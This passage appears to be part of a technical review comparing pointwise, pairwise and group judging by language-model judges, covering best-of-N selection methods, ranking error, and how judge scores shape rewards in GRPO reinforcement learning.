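The parameter $\nu$ controls how common ties are. At $\nu = 0$ there are no ties, and the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. At $\nu = 2$, two candidates with equal scores tie half the time. The chance of a tie falls as the scores move apart.

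The model describes the judge's behaviour without correcting it. Suppose a judge prefers J to S in 60% of trials, prefers S in 20% and calls a tie in 20%. Fitted to this pair alone, the model gives a gap of $\log(60/20) \approx 1.10$, exactly what the ordinary model would give if the ties were left out. The two queries are equivalent, but the data used to fit the model doesn't include that fact.

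### Turning many comparisons into one score

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the comparisons gives each candidate a single number, so the final ranking has no cycles. This works well for ranking whole chatbots, where errors on individual instructions partly average out. Xu and colleagues compared 20 chatbots using each in turn as the baseline, and only 20% kept the same rank throughout. Comparing every chatbot with every other and fitting one set of scores removed the dependence on a baseline. It also raised the correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 0.950 to 0.964, after adjusting for response length.

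For a single prompt, a fitted score can hide a cycle without resolving it. In the cycle of J, C and S, each query has one win and one loss, so all three get the same score. The result can also depend on how many variants of each query the generator writes. If the generator adds two queries that the judge treats like S, C comes first with three wins and one loss. If it adds two that the judge treats like J instead, S comes first with the same record, and the system answers 201.

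Grouping by result doesn't remove this dependence when the method averages the votes of all members, as R³-SQL does. C wins three of the four votes when there are three queries like S and one like J, but only one when there are three like J and one like S. The selected answer changes even though the judge's verdicts on the original queries are the same in both cases.

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* notes that Elo ratings depend on the order of the comparisons because they update after each one. Fitting all the comparisons at once avoids this. But if one candidate wins every comparison, the fitted gap between its score and the others' grows without limit. *What Proves You Wrong* therefore interprets only the ranks in such cases, not the size of the gap.

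### Replacing a third candidate

A third candidate can also change how a listwise judge ranks two others, which Tripathi and colleagues call choice set sensitivity. They had judges rank responses A, B and C, then replaced C with D and checked whether the order of A and B reversed.

| Judge | Third response shown last (%) | Third response shown first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5 | 17.0 |
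| Llama 3 70B | 7.1 | 13.5 |

A and B stayed in the same positions, so swapping them cannot have caused the reversals. Reversals were more common when the replaced response came first, so its position still affects how much it influences the ranking. Tripathi and colleagues don't report how often A and B reverse when the same three responses are ranked twice, so some reversals could be random.

Comparing only two candidates at a time prevents a third from affecting an individual verdict, although the third can still affect a score fitted to many verdicts. When a judge sees all the candidates together, developers can vary the order of the list. Shi and colleagues put each candidate in every position once, which takes as many calls as there are candidates. This gives up the main advantage of judging them all in a single call, and it covers only a few of the possible orders. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge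 Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found the most position bias when judges ranked a list directly, and the least when they made pairwise comparisons first.

A preference between two candidates can reasonably depend on a third, because the third may contain useful information. For example, a result of 71 from one query can be a reason to doubt a result of 201 from another. To tell useful information from distraction, an experiment could replace the third candidate with an equivalent query. The new query would return the same result, so a reversed preference between the other two would more likely be an error.

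## Choosing the best of many solutions

Programming and mathematics benchmarks can test best-of-N selection directly, because hidden tests or a known answer show whether the judge picked a correct solution. Picking at random would on average score pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, while a perfect judge would score pass@N, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the N. The gap between the two is large even for strong models. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-6 Astra gains 13.0 percentage points from five attempts instead of one, and Claude Fable 5.1 gains 20.9.

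Joint judging usually closes more of this gap than pointwise scoring, but repeating the pointwise scoring can sometimes do as well. The choice of judge and criteria can matter more than the choice between joint and pointwise judging.

### Paired ratings and a Swiss tournament

In V1, Singh and colleagues' method, a model judges its own solutions two at a time. It reasons in writing, then rates both for correctness from 1 to 10. The solution with the higher rating wins, and equal ratings are a tie. The pointwise baseline uses the same model, the same scale and nearly the same instructions, but the model rates only one solution per call.

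V1 gives more weight to clear wins. If solutions $i$ and $j$ get ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, the comparison has the weight

$$w_{ij} = \max\left(\frac{|r_i - r_j|}{9},\ 0.1\right)$$

and the score of solution $i$ is its weighted win rate over all the opponents it met:

$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

Here $v_{ij}$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A solution that wins 9 to 3, loses 7 to 8 and ties 8 to 8 has a plain win rate of 0.50 but a weighted win rate of 0.82, because the 6-point win counts for more than the 1-point loss.

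Comparing every pair of 16 solutions would take 120 calls, so V1 compares only some of them. In the coverage phase, it starts with random pairs, then adds comparisons for any solution that has been compared with fewer than two others, preferring pairs with similar scores. The second phase works like a Swiss-system chess tournament, in which players face opponents with similar records. V1 sorts the solutions by score and compares each with one at most eight places below it. Singh and colleagues reason that comparing closely matched solutions gives the most information. The total number of comparisons is one, two or three times the number of solutions.

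With 16 solutions per problem, V1 did better than pointwise scoring on both code and mathematics. On CodeContests, a set of 165 programming problems, accuracy rose from 66.1% to 73.3% with GPT-OSS-20B and from 39.4% to 46.1% with Qwen3-4B. On LiveCodeBench v5, the two models gained 8.6 and 4.3 points. On the mathematics contest HMMT, they gained 10.0 and 6.7 points. HMMT has only 30 problems, so those gains amount to three and two more correct answers.

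The method also worked on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each, then judged them from the report and the patches, without the surrounding code or test results. V1 resolved 33.3% of the issues, compared with 28.3% for pointwise scoring and 26.3% for always taking the first patch.

V1 used up to three times as many judging calls as the baseline in these tests, so Singh and colleagues also compared the methods at an equal total of 64 calls for writing and judging. Pointwise scoring wrote 32 solutions and rated each once, while V1 wrote 16 solutions and made 48 comparisons. With Qwen3-4B, pointwise scoring solved about 33% of the programming problems and V1 about 45%, even though the pointwise judge had twice as many solutions to choose from. The amount of compute was not quite equal, because the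 judge must read two solutions for each comparison. The test also did not try having the pointwise judge rate the same 16 solutions three times each.

Comparison sometimes led to the worse patch. In one issue from Django, a web framework, combining two kinds of query condition caused an error. Pointwise scoring picked a short, correct fix, while V1 picked a longer patch that changed two files and broke something else. Singh and colleagues suggest that a more complex patch can look more thorough next to a simple one, much as an assertive tone misled the pairwise judges in Tripathi and colleagues' experiments.

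### Ties at the top of the scale

Pointwise scoring is weak partly because judges give too many solutions full marks. On one programming problem, Qwen3-4B gave 12 of its 16 solutions a score of 10 out of 10, though only four were correct. Pointwise selection returned one that was too slow for large inputs. Comparing it side by side with a faster algorithm made the difference in speed easier to see.

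The SWE-bench results show signs of the same problem. One pointwise ranking of seven numbered patches is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 5, and the other printed rankings are also mostly in numerical order. This would happen if many patches tied and the program left them in their original order. Ties would also help explain why pointwise scoring did only two points better than taking the first patch.

Ties don't explain every error. On another problem, only one of the 16 solutions was correct, and the pointwise judge gave it 8 and an incorrect one 10. A finer scale would not help if the judge really rates the incorrect solution higher. V1 picked the correct solution, which won all its comparisons.

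To reduce ties, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a probability-weighted average rating, as Tripathi and colleagues did. The judge reads two attempts at a task together and rates each on a 20-level scale, so this is joint scoring, like the grading of paired responses in MENLO. The method can also average over several criteria and repeated calls.

On Terminal-Bench 2, whole-number ratings tied in 26.7% of comparisons, and averaging 16 ratings cut this to 5.5%. The weighted scores never tied, and a single weighted score was about as accurate as the average of 16 whole-number ratings. Using 16 calls instead of one raised the weighted scores' accuracy slightly, from 74.7% to 77.5%.

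Two attempts to speed up a slow SQL query without changing its output show what the finer scores add. Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the pair 100 times with each kind of score.

| Score | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Incorrect attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Weighted average, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Weighted average, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

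If the ties had been broken at random, the whole-number ratings would have been right about 56 times, so the weighted scores contain real information. However, the weighted scores also produce 23 to 31 wrong verdicts where the whole-number ratings produced none.

The two attempts were nearly equivalent, and both produced a faster query. One agent checked its query against the original on the original database. The other ran this check on a copy with indexes it had added, which can change the order of tied rows and therefore which rows are in the first 500. The second agent's query failed the hidden test. The judge's written reasoning mentioned the unsound check but described it as a minor flaw, which is probably why the whole-number ratings were so often equal.

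Kwok and colleagues did not test whether the finer scale also helps in choosing among solutions when the judge rates them one at a time. The closest evidence comes from RoboReward 8B, a model that rates videos of robots. Using weighted averages and eight repeated ratings lowered its average error against human ratings from 1.11 to 0.72.

They did compare an ordinary pointwise judge with V1 and their own method.

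| Method | Judging calls for N solutions | SWE-bench Lite (%) | AIME (%) | HMMT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 0 | 23.5 | 71.5 | 52.0 |
| Pointwise | N | 29.7 | 83.3 | 63.5 |
| V1 | 3N | 31.0 | 86.0 | 73.3 |
| Kwok and colleagues | 2N | 33.0 | 90.0 | 73.3 |

Pointwise scoring came within 1.3 points of V1 on SWE-bench Lite, whereas Singh and colleagues reported a gap of 5.0 points. On HMMT it was still ten points behind V1. On each of the three benchmarks, about half or more of the improvement over a single attempt came from using a judge at all.

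### Errors that repetition removes, and errors that it doesn't

A judge may rank a wrong solution above a right one because one rating was off by chance, or because it consistently rates the wrong solution higher. Repeated ratings help only in the first case. Buvanesh and colleagues separate the two causes mathematically.

Take an incorrect solution $i$ and a correct solution $j$. Let $Z_{ij}$ be 1 if the incorrect solution scores at least as high as the correct one, and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as an error. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that $Z_{ij} = 1$. Since $Z_{ij}$ is always 0 or 1, it equals its own square, and

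$$p_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[Z_{ij}] = \mathbb{E}[Z_{ij}^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[Z_{ij}]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Z_{ij}) = p_{ij}^2 + p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$$

The ideal value of $Z_{ij}$ is 0, so $p_{ij}^2$ is the squared bias and $p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$ is the variance. Their averages over all pairs of an incorrect and a correct solution add up to the ranking error, which is the share of such pairs in the wrong order. If a judge gets a pair wrong half the time, the error of 0.5 is 0.25 squared bias and 0.25 variance. If it gets the pair wrong 95% of the time, the squared bias is about 0.90 and the variance about 0.05. If a judge gives every solution a 10, all of its error is squared bias.

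Averaging more ratings makes the order of a pair more predictable, whether or not that order is correct. Suppose the difference between two single ratings is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the correct solution is rated 0.5 higher on average. Comparing one rating of each solution gives the wrong order 31% of the time, while comparing averages of 16 ratings each does so 2% of the time. If the incorrect solution is rated 0.5 higher instead, averaging raises the error rate from 69% to 98%. Extra ratings can therefore lower the measured bias at first by reducing errors on pairs where the correct solution is rated higher on average, but they increase errors on the other pairs.

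### Scoring random groups of four

Buvanesh and colleagues' method, SCORPIO, uses group ratings instead of a tournament. It randomly divides the $N$ solutions into groups of four and has the judge rate all four solutions in a group from 1 to 10 in one call. It repeats this $M$ times with new groups and returns the solution with the highest average rating. This takes $MN/4$ calls.

GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B each judged their own solutions, in pools of 128 per problem, using SCORPIO, V1 or repeated pointwise ratings. On HMMT and a set of logic puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points above that of the better alternative, and it matched that alternative's best result at a total dollar cost 17% to 41% lower.

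On LiveCodeBench v6, all three methods reached about the same best accuracy, so repeated pointwise ratings matched joint judging. V1 clearly led on code in Singh and colleagues' tests, but the pointwise judge rated each solution only once. Some of that lead may therefore have come from ties and random variation, which further ratings reduce.

Rating solutions jointly rather than pointwise also reduced bias, which repetition cannot fix, on both benchmarks where Buvanesh and colleagues varied the group size. But groups of eight had higher bias than smaller groups on LiveCodeBench, perhaps because it is harder to check so many programs in one call.

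One HMMT problem shows how comparing solutions can expose an error. The task is to find the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy three equations. The answer is 1/576, but a solver who assumes that all three numbers are greater than 1 finds only 576. Of GPT-OSS-20B's 128 solutions, 45 gave 1/576 and 67 gave 576, so choosing the most common answer would select the wrong one.

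Buvanesh and colleagues had the judge rate one of the wrong solutions 20 times alone and 20 times in random groups of four. It got a 10 in 19 of the ratings alone, but a 1 or a 2 in 17 of the ratings in groups. In one group, three solutions gave 576 and the fourth gave 1/576. The judge identified the conflict, derived that the numbers could be less than 1, and rated the three wrong solutions 1 and the correct one 10. A random group containing the wrong solution has about a 73% chance of also containing a correct one, so the judge usually had a conflicting answer to compare. This supports the earlier explanation for the chlorine queries, where a count of 201 looks plausible until another query returns 71.

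None of the experiments here tests whether a pointwise judge would do as well with a list of the other answers.

### How much of the error is left

As the number of ratings grew, SCORPIO's variance kept falling while its bias levelled off. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. Buvanesh and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that bias would eventually make up 91% to 99% of the error.

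That estimate is largely to be expected. With enough independent rounds, each solution's average settles at its expected rating, and the order of each pair becomes fixed unless their expected ratings are equal. The variance then disappears, so any remaining error must be bias. The size of that error is more informative. SCORPIO's accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below pass@128, so for about one problem in seven, the pool contained a correct solution that the judge did not pick.

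A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and judged summaries of the attempts in groups of four. Its accuracy also fell short of pass@8, levelling off about nine points below it. Variance again fell while bias persisted. This test included no pointwise judge, so it doesn't show how much judging in groups helped.

Changing the judge can reduce the remaining error. When GPT-OSS-20B replaced Qwen3.5-4B as the judge of Qwen's own programs, the ranking error on LiveCodeBench fell from 0.23 to 0.13 and accuracy rose from 57.0% to 71.6%. This accuracy gain is much larger than SCORPIO's lead over the other selection methods. Judges with similar bias can still make different mistakes. Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen disagreed on 13.9% of pairs, and each was right on about half of those.

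### Judging one aspect at a time

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* compares pointwise and pairwise judging using the same model and criteria. Five copies of the model act as judges, and each considers a different aspect of a solution, such as logical soundness or how it handles edge cases. In the pointwise version, each judge approves or rejects every solution separately, and the solution with the most approvals wins. In the pairwise version, the solutions enter a knockout tournament. In each match, every judge picks the solution that is better on its aspect, or neither, and the majority decides which one advances.

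A third version keeps the tournament but replaces the five aspect-specific judges with one judge that answers the general question "which solution is better?" five times. The table shows the results for eight GPT-5.2 solutions per problem, with GPT-5 mini as the judge.

| Task | Separate approval by aspect (%) | Pairwise by aspect (%) | Pairwise, general question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 78.0 | 82.7 | 69.3 |
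| HMMT | 36.6 | 39.8 | 31.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 12.7 | 15.0 | 11.0 |
| Finding a legal chess move | 62.0 | 70.0 | 61.7 |

With the aspects held fixed, comparison helped on all five tasks, including finding a strong chess move, and did so again with Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement excluded zero in seven of these ten cases. But a general pairwise judge did worse than separate approvals in nine of the ten. On AIME, dropping the aspects lowered the score by 13 points, while dropping the comparison lowered it by less than five.

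Ties also put the pointwise version at a disadvantage. With five judges, a solution could get only zero to five approvals, and a random draw settled ties among the eight solutions. Ratings from 1 to 10 by each judge would have given a finer score and might have narrowed the gap.

The same experiments tested a scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2 8B. On GPT-5.2's solutions, it was less accurate than separate approvals on every task, including AIME, where it scored 68.0% and they scored 78.0%. Both methods judge solutions one at a time, so the ten-point difference must come from the judges and their instructions.

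### The number of calls

As the number of solutions increases, the computation needed grows much faster for some methods than for others. The table gives the number of calls each method needs, assuming one judge and one order per pair. It also gives the total number of solutions read across all calls, counting repeats, because a call with four solutions takes more reading than a call with one.

| Method | Calls for N solutions | Calls, N = 16 | Calls, N = 128 | Solutions read, N = 128 |
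|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, one rating each | N | 16 | 128 | 128 |
| Random groups of four, one round | N/4 | 4 | 32 | 128 |
| Knockout tournament | N − 1 | 15 | 127 | 254 |
| V1 at its largest budget | 3N | 48 | 384 | 768 |
| Pivot tournament, three pivots | at most 4N − 6 | 58 | 506 | 1,012 |
| All pairs | N(N − 1)/2 | 120 | 8,128 | 16,256 |

The pivot tournament is Kwok and colleagues' way to avoid comparing all pairs. It first arranges the solutions in a random ring and compares each with its two neighbours, once in the first position and once in the second, so position bias tends to cancel. The best $k$ solutions become pivots, and each remaining solution meets every pivot. This takes at most

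$$N + k(N-k) + \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

comparisons.

The benefit of extra comparisons shrank quickly. Kwok and colleagues tested 20 attempts at each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, where a single attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. Comparing all pairs took 13,111 comparisons in total and raised accuracy to 67.4%. V1 used 1,400 comparisons, roughly a tenth as many, and reached 64.6%, about four fifths of the gain. One task is worth 1.1 points, so the two methods differ by only two or three tasks.

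Knockout tournaments need few matches but can eliminate the best solution early. In the aspect-wise tournaments on GPT-5.2's solutions, the judges preferred the correct chess move over an incorrect one 87.9% of the time. If a pool of eight contains only one correct move, that move must win three matches in a row, which it would do about 68% of the time if the matches were independent. A correct move was present in 80.0% of the pools. Accuracy on this task was 70.0% with a knockout, which took seven matches, and 75.7% when every pair met, which took 28.

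Running five judges in both orders multiplies these numbers by ten. A knockout of eight solutions then takes 70 calls, while separate approvals take 40, and it uses up to about four times as many input tokens as separate approvals.

It is less clear that V1's method of choosing pairs is better than choosing them at random. Singh and colleagues found that it scored 76.3% on LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 72.5% for random pairs, a difference of five problems. Buvanesh and colleagues found that random pairs reduced variance faster and led to similar or lower ranking error. The pairing may not be the reason for the disagreement, because the studies used pools of different sizes, and V1 counts weighted wins while SCORPIO averages the ratings.

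### Equivalent solutions in the same pool

All of these experiments measure how well a judge separates correct solutions from incorrect ones, not whether it treats equivalent solutions alike. Ranking error leaves out pairs in which both solutions are correct or both are incorrect, and accuracy depends only on which solution the judge picks. If two equivalent correct programs scored 10 and 4 and every incorrect one scored 2, both measures would be perfect.

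Singh and colleagues give one example of two equivalent patches, A and B, that make Python's `len` function work on a pipeline, an object that holds a list of processing steps. Both return the number of steps and differ only in where the new method appears in the file and in a one-line description. Out of eight candidates, V1 ranked A first and B fourth. Pointwise scoring ranked B first and A sixth, though ties may account for that ranking. Both patches resolved the issue, so the inconsistency did not affect whether it was fixed.

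V1's instructions partly encourage such differences. For programs, V1 instructs the judge to prefer the more robust solution when both appear correct. For mathematics, it instructs the judge to grade only the final answer, so two solutions with the same answer should tie. Many comparisons in V1's Swiss phase may also be between equivalent solutions, because that phase pairs solutions with similar scores. Grouping solutions by result, as R³-SQL does, would avoid these comparisons wherever the system can run the solutions.

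Similar code isn't always equivalent either. Another pair of patches added the same check before the same line of code, but one patch failed to indent that line and didn't work. Pointwise scoring chose the broken patch, while V1 chose the working one. A judge that ignored small layout differences in order to treat equivalent programs alike would miss this error, because indentation affects what a Python program does.

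Sometimes a user wants to choose between correct solutions by their surface form. Adding a conciseness judge with three times the normal weight to the aspect-wise tournaments made the selected mathematics solutions 8% to 16% shorter, and no setting lost more than three correct answers.

None of the four papers reports a test of whether equivalent solutions are scored equally, though the benchmarks already contain most of what such a test requires. For each problem, an experimenter could group the solutions by final answer or by their outputs on the hidden tests, then measure how much the scores vary within each group under each format.

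## Rewards for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, every score affects what the language model learns, not just the highest one. A common training algorithm is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the language model writes several responses, and a reward model or checker gives each one a reward $r_i$. GRPO converts the reward into an advantage

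$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative advantages less likely. The "group" in the name is the whole set of responses to a prompt, which can contain several equivalence groups.

### Small differences after normalisation

Suppose four responses are equally correct and score 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79. The mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is about 0.007, so the advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 would give the same advantages. If a checker instead gave two correct responses 1 and two wrong responses 0, the advantages would be +1 and −1. A gap of 0.02 between equivalent responses can therefore affect training more than the difference between right and wrong answers.

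When all the responses are equivalent, they have the same prompt and result terms, so subtracting the mean leaves only the surface terms. Dividing by $s$ then removes their scale. A reward model with surface terms half as large would produce the same advantages, so making the model more consistent doesn't help with these prompts unless the differences disappear almost completely. The margin that RewardBench 2's Ties test requires between correct and incorrect answers doesn't help either, because a prompt with only correct responses has no such margin.

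Surface form can still decide which responses training favours when their results differ. The scores of the three chlorine queries give advantages of +1.40 for the wrong query with a join, −0.85 for the wrong one with a subquery and −0.56 for the correct one, so training would make the correct query less likely.

The harm depends on whether the differences in reward are random. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) notes that GRPO may reinforce some responses at random when reward noise exceeds the true differences in quality. Random errors partly cancel over many prompts, although they make training less efficient. A consistent preference for joins would push the model toward joins on every prompt.

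Some developers, including Singh and colleagues, leave out the division by $s$. The advantages in the first example would then be +0.01, 0, 0 and −0.01, compared with ±0.5 for two correct and two wrong responses. Leaving out the division removes the magnification, but training still favours the same surface form.

### Win rates and tournament ranks

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the same magnification in image generation and call it "illusory advantage". They found that training on pointwise scores made images oversaturated or unnaturally dark while the scores kept rising. Their alternative compares every pair of images generated for a prompt and uses each image's win rate as its reward.

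On the paper's own benchmark of how well images match their prompts, the starting model scored 61.3. Training it with the best pointwise reward raised the score to 63.6, while training it with win rates from pairwise comparisons raised the score to 69.5. But the pointwise reward came from UnifiedReward and the comparisons came from UnifiedReward-Think, which reasons before it answers. Because the reward model changed along with the format, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from using comparisons.

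GRPO also normalises win rates, so using them doesn't solve the problem for equivalent outputs. If a judge must name a winner in every pair and ranks four equivalent responses without cycles, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The resulting advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, about as extreme as those from the pointwise scores. Wang and colleagues count the wider spread of win rates as a benefit, but it is one only if the images differ in quality.

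*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to train agents to plan trips and write research reports. When a judge repeatedly scored the same responses to one example query, the random variation in its scores was about as large as the differences between responses. *ArenaRL* replaces the scores with ranks from a knockout tournament. To keep strong responses from meeting early, the judge first compares each response with a reference response, and the results determine the draw. Ranking eight responses takes 14 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair, and each comparison presents the two responses in both orders.

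The seeded knockout worked almost as well as comparing every pair. On travel planning, agents trained with it beat reference answers in 32.5% of comparisons, against 32.9% for all pairs and 30.2% for an unseeded double-elimination tournament. In the main experiment, the tournament-trained agent reached 41.8%, while GRPO with pointwise scores stayed at 16.4%, no better than before reinforcement learning. However, the pointwise judge read only the final answer, while the tournament judge also read the agent's reasoning and tool use, so the gap reflects more than the switch from pointwise scores to a tournament.

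The tournament produces a complete ranking, which GRPO converts to the same set of advantages whether the responses differ greatly or are all equivalent. With eight responses, the top-ranked one gets +1.53 and the bottom-ranked one gets −1.53.

A confidence threshold can prevent some of these arbitrary wins. *ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares generated videos of cars and counts a win only if the judge is at least 85% confident. If no pair reaches that threshold, all the candidates get the same reward. The judge's formula also combines both orders of a pair, so swapping two images can't change which one it prefers. Built on the same frozen image model, the pairwise judge predicted 95% of preferences correctly and a pointwise judge 91%. The researchers also used each as a reward and found the pairwise results better, but they show only example images.

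The average win rate is also always one half if ties count as half a win. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this affects training. The average reward cannot rise however much the model improves, because one response's win rate can rise only if another's falls. Developers therefore need some other measure of progress, such as comparisons with the starting model.

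Gao and colleagues also show that adding a win-rate bonus to an ordinary reward gives the bonus more weight than intended. With $K$ responses and no division by $s$, its weight relative to the ordinary reward is multiplied by

$$\frac{K}{K-1}$$

This doubles the bonus for two responses but raises it by only 14% for eight. They also prove that rewards based on comparisons can produce updates that don't follow any single objective. For intuition, suppose a judge has cyclic preferences: J over C, C over S and S over J. A model that mostly writes C gets more reward for J. Once it mostly writes J, it gets more reward for S, and then for C again.

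### Ranking answers that have passed a checker

A developer may want to distinguish between responses with the same final answer. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, trained a model to answer questions about images and found that some correct answers came after reasoning that contradicted them. In one case, the model derived −11 but answered 10. When the reward depended only on the answer, the share of responses with a correct answer but inconsistent reasoning rose from 2% to 6% during training.

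Their method first checks the final answers, then shows all the correct responses to a judge in one call. The judge sorts them into tiers, with ties allowed. If $K$ responses are correct, each one's score is

$$\frac{\text{responses ranked below it} + \tfrac12\,(\text{responses tied with it})}{K-1}$$

The method subtracts the average of these scores from each one and adds the result to a reward of 1 for correctness. Suppose the judge ranks four correct responses, with A first, B and C tied for second, and D last. Their total rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Wrong responses get 0, so every correct response still earns more than every wrong one. If the judge ties all the correct responses, each earns 1.

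To measure stability, the researchers calculated rewards four times for the same eight responses to each of 500 prompts. The average variance of a response's reward across the four runs was 0.026 when the judge scored each response separately and 0.016 when it ranked the correct ones together. This variance measures repeatability, not whether equivalent responses get equal rewards. If the average includes wrong responses, part of the reduction is automatic because their ranking bonus is always zero.

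Results on the task also improved. The table shows averages over five benchmarks, with 500 questions from each. The last column counts a correct answer only if another AI judge found the reasoning consistent with that answer.

| Reward | Correct answer (%) | Correct answer and consistent reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 49.0 | 47.3 |
| Checker only | 53.6 | 47.4 |
| Checker and separate scores | 53.8 | 52.3 |
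| Checker and joint ranking | 55.9 | 54.7 |

Most of the improvement in reasoning came from adding a judge at all, and joint ranking added another 2.4 points. Four ways of turning the ranking into rewards all did better than separate scores, with results between 53.2% and 54.7%. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because the version with separate scores also rewarded wrong answers for good reasoning, while the ranking version gave wrong answers no reward. A fairer test would have given separate scores only to correct answers.

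### Training a model to judge its own programs

Pairwise comparisons can also help in training without setting the reward for the outputs. In V1-PairRL, Singh and colleagues train one model both to write programs and to judge them in pairs. A program receives a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, so programs with the same test results get equal rewards. The comparisons train only the model's ability to judge programs.

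For each pair, the model gives both programs a score $v$ between 0 and 1. The correct value $y$ is 1 for a program that passes the tests and 0 for one that fails. The reward for judging programs A and B is

$$\frac12 \sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} \mathbb{1}\big(|v_i - y_i| \le 0.2\big)\,\big(1 - |v_i - y_i|\big)$$

The training includes pairs of correct programs, and the model earns the full reward only by scoring both 1. Scores of 1 and 0.9 earn 0.95, but scores of 1 and 0.7 earn only 0.5, because the second score is too far from the correct value. This penalises a large gap between the scores of equivalent correct programs, which training only on correct-versus-incorrect pairs does not do directly.

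Pairs of two incorrect programs are left out because the model could earn the reward for judging them by writing empty programs, which are easy to recognise as wrong. The limit of 0.2 prevents the model from giving every program a safe score of 0.5.

Singh and colleagues compared this model with a pointwise twin, which learned to judge programs one at a time. For each problem, each model chose among 16 of its own programs, using the judging format it had learned. The pairwise model solved 53.9% of the problems in LiveCodeBench v5, and the pointwise model solved 47.4%. The pairwise model also led by 6.8 points on LiveCodeBench v6 and 7.3 points on CodeContests. These gaps reflect both the training and the selection method, and the pairwise model made two comparisons per program.

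Results for single programs measure writing ability alone, because they involve no selection. On CodeContests, the pairwise model's success rate was about six percentage points above that of its pointwise counterpart and 8.7 points above that of a model trained only to write programs. Learning to compare programs therefore seems to have made the model better at writing them. The experiment doesn't show whether comparisons make a better reward for writing, since tests determined that reward for all three models.

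### Keeping pointwise scores for training

Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue for pointwise rewards in *Think Before You Score*. They train an image reward model on preference pairs, but the model scores each image separately when it is used to train an image generator.

One reason is that comparing every pair takes many more calls. Some of their training runs use 24 images per prompt, which would require 276 calls instead of 24. Comparing only some pairs takes fewer calls, but an image's reward then depends on which other images it is compared with. The researchers also found that general-purpose models often gave contradictory answers when they compared the same two images in the opposite order. Qwen3.5-9B did so on 54.7% of pairs and the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B on 25.5%.

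These objections apply to some kinds of comparison more than others. Jia and colleagues' joint ranking needs only one call per prompt, and swapping the images can't change the preference of the judge in *ReinDriveGen*. The dependence on other candidates is harder to avoid, since any relative reward changes when the other responses change.

With a Bradley-Terry reward, the pointwise model trained on pairs kept earning more by widening the gap between two images' scores, even after it had ranked them correctly, so scores drifted towards the ends of the scale. Bai and colleagues replaced this with a fixed reward. The model scores each image several times, and each score for the preferred image earns 1 if it exceeds the other image's average by a set margin, and 0 otherwise. This prevents extreme scores because widening the gap past the margin earns nothing more, but it doesn't teach the model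 to score equivalent images equally, because every pair has a preferred image.

The trained model ranked 58.2% of edited image pairs correctly on one benchmark, even though it scored each image separately. Its base model, Qwen3.5-9B, ranked 51.4% correctly when comparing the images directly. As in text-to-SQL, training can matter more than whether a model scores outputs separately or compares them. The reward model also improved every image generator tested, but the experiments did not include one trained with pairwise rewards.

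Bai and colleagues see it as an advantage that their model's scores kept varying within each group during training. After 300 steps, the standard deviation had fallen by 14.9%, compared with 50.5% for a larger reward model, EditScore. Yet the generators trained with the two models scored almost the same on one editing benchmark, at 4.52 and 4.51. More variation helps only if it reflects differences in quality, so it would be a fault among equivalent outputs.

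### One reward for each equivalence group

The simplest way to stop training on surface form is to give every member of an equivalence group the same reward. A checker does this, and developers can use checkers more often in training because training prompts often come with a reference answer or tests.

A developer without a checker could run the candidates and give each one the average score of its group. The table shows the advantages of the three chlorine queries under each kind of reward.

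| Query | Separate scores | Group average | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a join | +1.40 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| Wrong, with a subquery | −0.85 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| Correct | −0.56 | −1.41 | +1.41 |

Averaging gives the two wrong queries the same score but pushes the model further from the correct one, because the wrong group still has the higher average.

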